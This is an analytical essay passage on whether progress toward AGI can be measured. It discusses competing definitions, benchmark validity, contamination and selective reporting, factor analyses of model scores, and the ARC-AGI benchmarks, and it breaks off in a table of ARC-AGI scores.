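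In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of AGI worsens six "traps". The illusion of consensus is the assumption that everyone who uses the term has the same goal. The second trap is bad science, which a vague goal encourages because researchers can read almost any result as support if nobody has said what would count as failure. Presuming value-neutrality means treating the choice of which abilities matter as purely technical. In a goal lottery, the field's goals depend on money or luck. Generality debt builds up when developers rely on a system's supposed generality to put off deciding what it is for. Normalized exclusion is the habit of leaving other disciplines and affected communities out of these decisions.

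Two of the traps, the illusion of consensus and the encouragement of bad science, bear most directly on measurement. Most of the others concern who should choose the field's goals, and would be a problem even if AGI were perfectly defined. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count at least eight meanings in machine learning for "generality" alone. For example, it can mean that a model handles text, images and sound, or that it copes with tasks it has never seen.

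"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" argues that researchers should pursue many specific goals instead of AGI. It concedes that a better definition of AGI might avoid some of the traps it describes, but argues that the hype around the word would persist. That may be so, but specific goals have problems too. A benchmark score is a very specific goal, and laboratories have still pursued scores at the expense of what the scores were meant to measure.

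LeCun objects to the word "general" and has argued that general intelligence doesn't exist, because human intelligence is itself highly specialised. A simple calculation supports him. A grid of 100 black or white pixels can show 2¹⁰⁰ different images, or about 10³⁰. To learn an arbitrary way of sorting them into two groups, a brain would have to store one bit for each image, but the human brain has only about 10¹⁴ connections. People can therefore learn practically none of the possible ways to sort the images.

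But the ones they can't learn have no pattern, and nobody needs them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has replied that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. LeCun still has a target, human-level AI, so his complaint is more about the name than about whether progress is measurable.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that nobody agrees on a definition of AGI, but they don't think this is the main problem. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they ask why, if AGI is so momentous, it wouldn't be obvious when someone had built it. They argue that AGI marks no sudden change in the properties or effects of AI systems, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give nobody a reason to act. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarizes their argument as saying that the effects of AI will depend on how it spreads over a long period.

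The best-known contract that depended on a declaration of AGI was OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which let OpenAI's board end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology by declaring that the company had achieved AGI. According to *Why there is no AGI*, a Substack post by natlikethat, the companies replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032 when they rewrote the agreement on 27 April 2026.

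Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a stronger objection to announcing AGI's arrival than to measuring progress toward it, because progress can occur even if no single point marks when AGI arrives.

### A definition that nobody can compute

The most precise definition is the one by Legg and Hutter that Marcus and his colleagues cite, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It condenses about 70 other definitions, as Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) note in *On the Measure of a Model*. Legg and Hutter also turned it into a formula for what they called universal intelligence:

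Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set *E*

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, that responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is never more than 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
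- *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The agent's score adds up the reward it earns in every possible environment, but each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose there were two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that earned the full reward in the simpler one and nothing in the other would score 0.125, while a generalist that earned 70% of the reward in both would score 0.109. The formula covers a wide range of environments, as the definition in words requires, but an agent that succeeds in only a few simple ones can outscore a more general agent.

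Nobody can calculate Υ. To find an environment's complexity, a researcher would have to rule out every program shorter than the best one found so far. Some of those programs run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Joel Veness approximated Υ in 2011 by testing simple agents on randomly generated short programs, but such a test covers far less than everything a system like Astra might be asked to do.

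*K* also depends on which programming language the researcher uses to write the shortest program. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the right language can put even a very simple agent close to the top of the scale. This seemingly technical choice determines how much each environment counts, and therefore which agents rate as intelligent. The result supports Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who give universal intelligence as an example of a definition presumed to be value-neutral.

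Dhar and colleagues propose dropping "intelligence" and measuring generality directly, as a model's average performance on tasks drawn from a distribution *Q*. Anyone can estimate this average once *Q* is chosen, but the result depends on that choice. If nine tenths of the tasks are programming, a system built for programming will look general.

They add a measure of generality, which is higher when a model's successes are spread over a narrower range of difficulty. By their formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 has a generality of about 3.5, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 2 has a generality of about 1.2, even though the second can do everything the first can and more. The measure may help describe how predictable a model is, but it can fall as the model improves, so it can't track progress by itself.

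### Ten abilities from human testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a more practical approach and defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". It specifies what this includes using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. Each group suggests a broad ability, such as reasoning or working memory.

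The definition has ten areas, each worth 10% of the total. A score of 100% would mean AGI.

| Area | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | comprehension, composition, usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction, induction, planning | 0% | 7% |
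| Working memory | holding and changing information | 2% | 4% |
| Memory storage | retaining new information | 0% | 0% |
| Memory retrieval | fluent recall without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | understanding and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | reading, reacting, simple sums | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

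The total more than doubled in under two and a half years. Mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning contributed 13 of the 30 points gained, while sight and hearing contributed 10. The score for memory storage, such as recalling the plot of a film seen last weekend, stayed at zero. This ability is close to the continual learning that Sutton thinks LLMs lack.

People grade the systems by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach different totals. An earlier version of their paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%. Nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models. In August, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the original paper's scores. This is a serious gap, because the best-known attempt to measure the distance to AGI includes no score for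 Astra.

### How one missing ability limits the total

A system that scored full marks in nine of the ten areas and zero in memory storage would get 90%, which sounds close to AGI even though the system couldn't learn a colleague's name. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example themselves and recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, blames the ordinary average, because it lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Other averages allow less of this. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, so that low scores count even more heavily. This is what each would give a system that scored 100% in the other nine areas:

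| Score in memory storage | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 30% | 93% | 89% | 81% |

Going from no memory to poor memory raises the score by one point with the ordinary average and by 79 points with the geometric mean. Fourati averages the results over a range of means, from the harmonic mean to the ordinary average, and gets 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

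The 24% is less reliable than it looks. One of GPT-5's scores is zero, so their geometric mean is also zero, but Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant and reports 16%. A constant a thousand times larger would give about 31%. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the Pro version scored about 18%. But the two scales are unrelated, and percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

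It is also unclear whether a missing ability should count this heavily. Henry Molaison, known in psychology as H.M., lost the ability to form lasting memories of new facts and events after brain surgery in 1953, but he still scored above average on an IQ test. A geometric mean that included memory storage would put his intelligence near zero, which is absurd. The ordinary average better describes how much of his mind was intact. But he couldn't have done most jobs without constant help, and the stricter averages reflect that better.

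### The weights and the human tests

Hendrycks and colleagues gave every area 10% to emphasise breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. The weights within areas are harder to defend. A system can earn three points for speaking naturally and keeping a conversation flowing, but only one for planning. LeCun thinks planning is one of the main things LLMs lack, so he would presumably give it more points than conversation.

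Leaving an area out gives it a weight of zero. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* notes that one standard list has sixteen broad human abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory ones. They wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory of human abilities but gives sensorimotor skills half the total weight. A system with a perfect mind and no body would score 100% on the first scale and 50% on the second.

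A deeper problem is that tests borrowed from human psychology may miss weaknesses that no healthy person would have. A short test can stand in for a broad ability in people because their abilities go together in familiar ways. An adult who can summarise a novel will almost always remember the next day having read it, so no examiner needs to check. GPT-5, however, got full marks for reading and writing but none for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the risk of missing such weaknesses by testing many narrow abilities separately, but they can only test for the weaknesses they think of.

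### Google DeepMind's frameworks

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg, published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* in March. The paper also uses ten categories, but they differ from those of Hendrycks and colleagues. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition combine several of the others.

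Evaluators would give a system a wide range of private tasks, and an independent third party would check both the tasks and the results. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. For each faculty, they would report the share of people the system outperformed.

Burnell and colleagues avoid arguments about weights by not adding the results up. They ask whether the system is above the human median in all ten faculties, or in the 99th percentile in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in every one. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share is larger, but most people would still fail even the median standard. A system could therefore fail it and still be as generally capable as a typical adult.

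DeepMind's older scale, the Levels of AGI, compares AI with skilled people instead. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that "competent AGI" must outperform half of them across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert AGI" must outperform 90%. A model might reason about contracts better than most school leavers but worse than most lawyers, so its rank depends on which group it is compared with. Todd adds that the scale's 2025 update still classed existing systems as "emerging", the level below competent.

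The 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues also treats tools differently from the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, though they recognise that a model with internet access might pass a history test by searching instead of remembering. Hendrycks and colleagues call reliance on search and very long inputs a "capability contortion" that hides missing memory. A model that relies on surrounding software to save notes between sessions might therefore do well on memory under the first framework and badly under the second.

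DeepMind's new framework has not yet settled whether progress toward AGI can be measured, because the paper profiles only hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that existing benchmarks leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they are working with academics to fill those gaps.

### What the objection does to each side

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applied several kinds of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on performance. It failed under definitions based on human psychology or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One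 person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so this is more a demonstration than a finding, but it explains how people can disagree about whether the same system is AGI.

Definitions don't account for the whole dispute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues also say that people with similar training, working from the same definition and data, still reach very different conclusions.

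The claim that there has been no progress toward AGI depends on a definition of AGI, as does the claim that AGI is here. A critic who says that AGI is meaningless therefore cannot also say that laboratories are no closer to it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to abandon the goal but don't say how far away it is, so they avoid this contradiction. Deutsch has a target but no scale for measuring partial progress toward it.

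When there is a scale for measuring progress toward AGI, it is easier to agree on whether a system has improved than on whether it is AGI. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' areas, so changing the weights could never make its total lower. The totals would be equal only if all the weight went to memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where the two models scored the same. Anyone who accepts these grades and still says there was no progress has to argue that the other seven areas don't matter.

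The size of the improvement depends on the weights. It would be 70 percentage points if only reasoning counted, and zero if only memory storage did. The comparison ends in August 2025. Astra did worse than its predecessor on some of Artificial Analysis's tests, so a new grading might show losses as well as gains, and the weights could then determine whether the overall score rose or fell.

*A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus co-wrote with 32 others, describes the rise from 27% to 57% as rapid progress. He would therefore find it difficult to say that the work up to GPT-5 brought AGI no closer. He can still consistently say that the remaining 43 points are the hard ones, or that a system with no lasting memory is nowhere near AGI.

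## Whether test scores measure general ability

The rise from 27% to 57% that Hendrycks and colleagues report and the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index both come from test scores. They are evidence of progress toward AGI only if the tests measure what people think they measure. Psychologists call this property construct validity. A construct is something, such as reasoning ability, that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from behaviour.

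### The parts of construct validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems that OpenAI researchers released in 2021 and described as useful for probing "informal reasoning ability". In one problem, a family has 180 children, with five boys for every seven girls, and the boys share $3,900. The model has to work out that each boy gets $52. GSM8K therefore uses arithmetic to test the construct of reasoning.

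Content validity is the extent to which a test covers everything it is meant to measure. GSM8K covers arithmetic word problems well, but it does not test other parts of reasoning, such as finding the flaw in an argument or weighing conflicting evidence. It also tests calculation as well as reasoning. A model that sets up a problem correctly but multiplies wrongly gets no credit, so GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would make the calculation part of the scoring, so that results don't depend on whether the tester supplies a calculator.

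A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they correlate less with those of tests of different abilities. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests, including GSM8K. The table shows some of the correlations they found, where 1 means the scores on two tests rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

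| Test | Correlation with GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Statistics, algebra and econometrics | 0.80 |
| Health and medicine | 0.75 |
| Law, business ethics and philosophy | 0.73 |
| US history | 0.67 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.62 |

The first row is evidence of convergent validity. But GSM8K scores track knowledge of medicine more closely than they track elementary mathematics. This is partly because the elementary tests had only 40 to 50 questions, and short tests give noisier scores, which lowers correlations. Correcting for this with Ilić and Gignac's reliability figures raises the correlation with elementary mathematics to about 0.7, still below the corrected 0.77 for medicine. So GSM8K had poor discriminant validity in this sample. Its scores seem to reflect how good a model is at tests in general as much as how good it is at mathematics.

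Predictive validity is the extent to which scores predict performance outside the test. A company that wants a model to help children with homework needs to know whether GSM8K scores predict which model explains fractions best, and correlations with other tests can't show that. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics exam that bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

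According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a test score estimates how well a model would do on more questions of the same kind if the test questions are a large random sample of that kind and the developer did not use them to build the model. Any claim about other kinds of mathematics, or about reasoning in general, needs further evidence.

### A benchmark for everything

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) published the first full statement of this criticism of AI research in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They objected that researchers treat a few influential benchmarks as milestones toward flexible, general systems. The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. He finds rooms for various kinds of things, and then a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

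Two of their cases are ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE). GLUE consists of nine tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and none of them requires a model to write anything. A fair sample of general ability would have to come from a list of everything a general system might do. Nobody has such a list, so benchmark designers choose tasks based on what they have available or think is important.

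Raji and colleagues are right about content validity, but a narrow test can still be a good indicator of a broad ability. Vocabulary tests are an example in people, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Finding out whether this is also true of AI models requires data on how their scores on different tests correlate.

### How researchers build and justify benchmarks

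Bean and colleagues checked how well researchers justify their benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both a benchmark and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored the answers and what its creators claimed.

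Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. So only about 41% of the papers had a widely accepted definition of what they measured. Only 53.4% of all the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. If one model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and another answers 84, chance could easily produce that gap. The second model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 points lower than the first's to 15 points higher. With the 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set, the same four-point gap would be fairly convincing. Gaps between leading models are often small because many benchmarks are saturated. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study that found high or very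 high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

The review has limits. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some that appear in launch announcements. It assessed how well researchers had justified their tests, so a poorly justified test could still measure something real.

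### Contamination

Contamination means that test problems, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. A model that would score 60% on a benchmark without memorising any answers would score 72% if it had memorised the answers to a random 30% of the problems.

GSM8K's problems have been public since 2021. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote a new set of the same kind, called GSM1k. Bean and colleagues cite this experiment as one in which models did significantly worse on the new problems, and they conclude that contamination has probably contributed to the rise in GSM8K scores. Some families of models did do noticeably worse on GSM1k, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Contamination therefore inflated some scores but does not explain why the best models did well.

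A slower form of the same problem also remains when the questions are replaced. Researchers try many methods on a popular benchmark and keep the ones that raise the score. Bean and colleagues point out that these methods will suit that benchmark particularly well.

### Selective reporting

Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by public vote. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million of these contests and found that the organisers had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

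Reporting the highest of many scores exaggerates ability even if every score was measured fairly. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would be about 10 points too high on average. Meta's versions presumably did differ in quality, and releasing the best one is ordinary product development. The exaggeration comes from publishing the score used to choose that version instead of testing it again.

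Companies that take part in many contests also collect questions and votes that they can train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% in an experiment, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may be real improvement at answering the questions people ask, but the experiment shows how much training on similar material can raise a score. This effect is the *T* in the earlier example of a laboratory preparing for a test.

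Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete in the Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared less often than its rivals. They disclose this, and much of their data is public, so others can check the main findings.

### A developer's access to the problems

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024 and kept private to keep them out of models' training data. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In January 2025, Epoch confirmed that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, but not a set that Epoch had held back. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them.

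The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This does not prove that OpenAI misused its access to the problems, because the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have allowed more computing time, and Epoch used an updated set of problems. But outsiders could not rule out misuse. Even without training on the problems, a developer can use them to choose between versions of a model or to adjust the harness. The usual remedy is for someone other than the developer to hold the problems and run the test.

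### Faulty problems

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems. A model has to change the code to solve each one, and automatic tests check the result. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder, the audit found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A programmer who solved every problem correctly might therefore score only 84%.

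Faults of this kind hide ability. If they caused scores to stop rising at a little over 80%, a critic might mistake the benchmark's limit for a limit in the models. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which makes the scores even harder to interpret. A model that remembers the original solution can pass a test that would reject a different but equally good one. OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

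OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so its audit was unlikely to find tests that were too lenient, but such tests exist. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents, seven of which had flawed tasks. On one of them, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks.

Mathematics benchmarks have errors too. When Epoch revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A wrong answer in the key usually lowers the scores of good models, since they are the most likely to give the right one. So faulty problems don't consistently favour either side of the dispute about progress.

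### Scores on different tests rise together

The strongest evidence that scores measure something general is that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others. If each gain came from tricks that worked on only one test, a model's mathematics score would be a poor predictor of its law score.

Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago. They summarise it with a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. To see how this works, take three tests on which every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.8. Researchers first rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 3. (Variance is a measure of how widely scores differ.) They then look for the weighted combination of the three tests that captures as much of this variance as possible. Because the correlations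 are equal, so are the weights, and the combination captures

1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6

of the 3 units, or about 87%. If the tests were unrelated, no combination could capture more than a third.

In people, mental tests typically correlate with each other at 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 across their 591 models and a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported that the general factor accounted for 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks.

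Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a lower figure, about half. It uses a more varied set of tests, including some in which models operate a computer or play a game, and it had to estimate many missing scores. Across a smaller set of benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between model rankings on tests of the same type and 0.68 on tests of different types. Models that do well in one subject therefore tend to do well in others, though the correlation is somewhat weaker than between tests in the same subject.

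Not every study finds a single factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three, which roughly correspond to comprehension, reasoning and predicting text. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a method for rating what test questions require, attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that are not diverse enough. For example, five written tests of school and university subjects will look more alike than five tests that include driving a car.

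### What could produce a general factor

Release dates could explain why the scores are correlated. If newer models do better on two tests, scores on those tests will be correlated in a sample that runs from 2019 to 2025. When Krakauer compared each model's score with the score expected for its release date, the first factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so release dates account for some of the correlation but not most of it. Among models of the same age, those that were better at one test were usually better at the others.

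He also argues that the general factor is breaking up as companies build specialised reasoning models. Its share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% for those released from September 2024. But the later group contains only four models, which he says is too few to confirm a second factor. He puts more weight on the correlations that remain after the general factor is removed, most of which are negative, with an average of −0.24. This is not evidence that models trade one ability for another, because the method would produce a similar figure anyway. All five tests contribute about equally to the dimension being removed, so the remainders have to cancel out, which makes their average correlation about −0.25.

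Model size may also explain the dominant factor in such studies. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that this factor mostly reflects the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. He built a statistical model that treats size as an influence on ability, separate from ability itself. It fitted the scores better than the usual method and no longer had such a dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac's data suggest that size is only part of the explanation. Size had a correlation of 0.54 with their general factor, which accounts for about 29% of the differences in that factor, although the relationship was not a straight line. Half of their models had about 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the result may not apply to the largest systems.

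If network size is the main cause, progress is real, because a larger network would score higher in many subjects at once. Kearns objects that such a factor shows how a developer built a model, when people wanted to know what the model can do.

Shared training data is harder to rule out. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose each of three tests draws on 100 small, unrelated skills, 80 of which are common to all three. If models acquire each skill independently, every pair of tests will have a correlation of 0.8, and the first factor will again account for 87% of the variance. Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so a model that has absorbed more of that text will do better on many tests. Such a model would have a broad range of skills, but it might have no special ability to handle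 a problem that required a skill it hadn't learned.

Companies' own efforts could also produce the pattern. The post on "Claudiness" compares two possible worlds. In one, a single deep ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the other, each ability takes separate work, but customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on every ability. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

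The post finds slight evidence for the second world in a smaller dimension that separates Claude models from the rest. Claude models are relatively good at tasks that require a series of actions, which Anthropic has concentrated on, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. This dimension is barely distinguishable from noise, and Epoch AI does not treat it as strong evidence. The models at either end of it date from 2024 and 2025, so newer Claude models may not share the weakness in mathematics.

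These results are evidence against the idea that laboratories train models specifically for one test at a time, but they can't rule out training for all of the tests at once. In the earlier example, gains in *G* would produce a general factor, and so would simultaneous gains in many kinds of *T*.

The factor also does not measure how close models are to AGI. It describes differences between models, and a group of weak students can have a general factor as strong as that of a group of brilliant ones. It misses any ability that every model lacks, however important, because a test on which they all score zero has no variance to explain. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new memories in the grading by Hendrycks and colleagues, so a factor analysis of models like these would leave that ability out.

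Epoch AI suggests distinguishing the two possibilities by finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether models' scores on it follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure what is unusual for them. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so a collection of well-known unusual tests would make the models look less general than they are.

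## Whether systems can solve problems unlike those they were trained on

The ARC-AGI series is the best-known attempt to build a benchmark from problems that models have not practised. François Chollet, who started it in 2019, later accused OpenAI of setting back progress toward AGI. His tests carry unusual weight in this dispute because he is a critic and, for the latest version, said early on what a rapid rise in scores would mean.

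### Intelligence as efficient learning

In his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence", Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying enough practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 50 hands and the other after 50 million, the first is more intelligent by his definition, unless its programmer gave it the strategy.

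The paper turns this idea into a formula. A system gets more credit for a task if it becomes more skilled, or if the task differs more from what it practised. It gets less credit if it started with more relevant knowledge or needed more experience. Its intelligence within a range of tasks is its average credit across them. Like Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, the formula relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it for a real system.

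The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is Chollet's practical substitute. He tried to keep prior knowledge from giving any test-taker an advantage by making the tasks require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper on the third version, rules out words, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green meaning "go".

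### The three versions

An ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. Each pair has an input and the output that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. In one kind of task, the rule is to keep the largest shape and erase everything else. People take about 30 seconds per task on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. In one task, a key shows small coloured shapes, each with a different number of holes. The solver has to colour each grey shape elsewhere in the grid to match the key shape with the same number of holes. People take about five minutes per task on average. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the series, tested the tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that every task was solvable.

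ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. In a game called ls20, the player moves a block through a maze. Stepping on a certain tile changes a symbol in the corner of the screen, and the level ends when the player reaches a door with a matching symbol. The player must work out all of this, including the goal, without instructions. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

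ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. The often-repeated statement that humans solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 therefore means that each game had some people who could finish it, not that a typical person could finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

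### How ARC-AGI-3 scores actions

A player's score depends on how many actions it takes as well as on whether it finishes. For each level, let *h* be the human baseline and *a* the number of actions the AI took:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, level 1 is worth 1/15 of the total and level 5 is worth 5/15. Here is a hypothetical result:

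| Level | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1/15 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2/15 | 13.3% |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3/15 | 20.0% |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 4/15 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0% | 5/15 | 0% |
| **Total** | | | | | **46.7%** |

This AI finished four of the five levels, three of them as efficiently as the baseline, but scored less than half the available marks. An AI that beats the baseline on a level earns a small bonus there, but the bonus can't make up for unfinished levels.

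The baseline is the median performer among the people who completed the level, which is a somewhat higher standard than "the typical person" because it excludes people who gave up. At launch, ARC Prize used an even higher baseline, the second-best of the ten testers, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.25% to 0.50% under the revised rules that ARC Prize published in April.

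Counting actions covers only part of Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence. It measures how much experience a system needs in the new game, but not how much relevant knowledge the system already had from training. The restriction to core knowledge is meant to address this, but it works only if the developer hasn't trained the model on thousands of similar games. A model also loses no points for the time it spends considering a move.

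### Scores from 2020 to 2026

| Date | Version | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| 2024 | 1 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| December 2024 | 1 | OpenAI o3 | 75.7% | within a $10,000 limit |
| December 2024 | 1 | o3 with 172 times the computing power | 87.5% | – |
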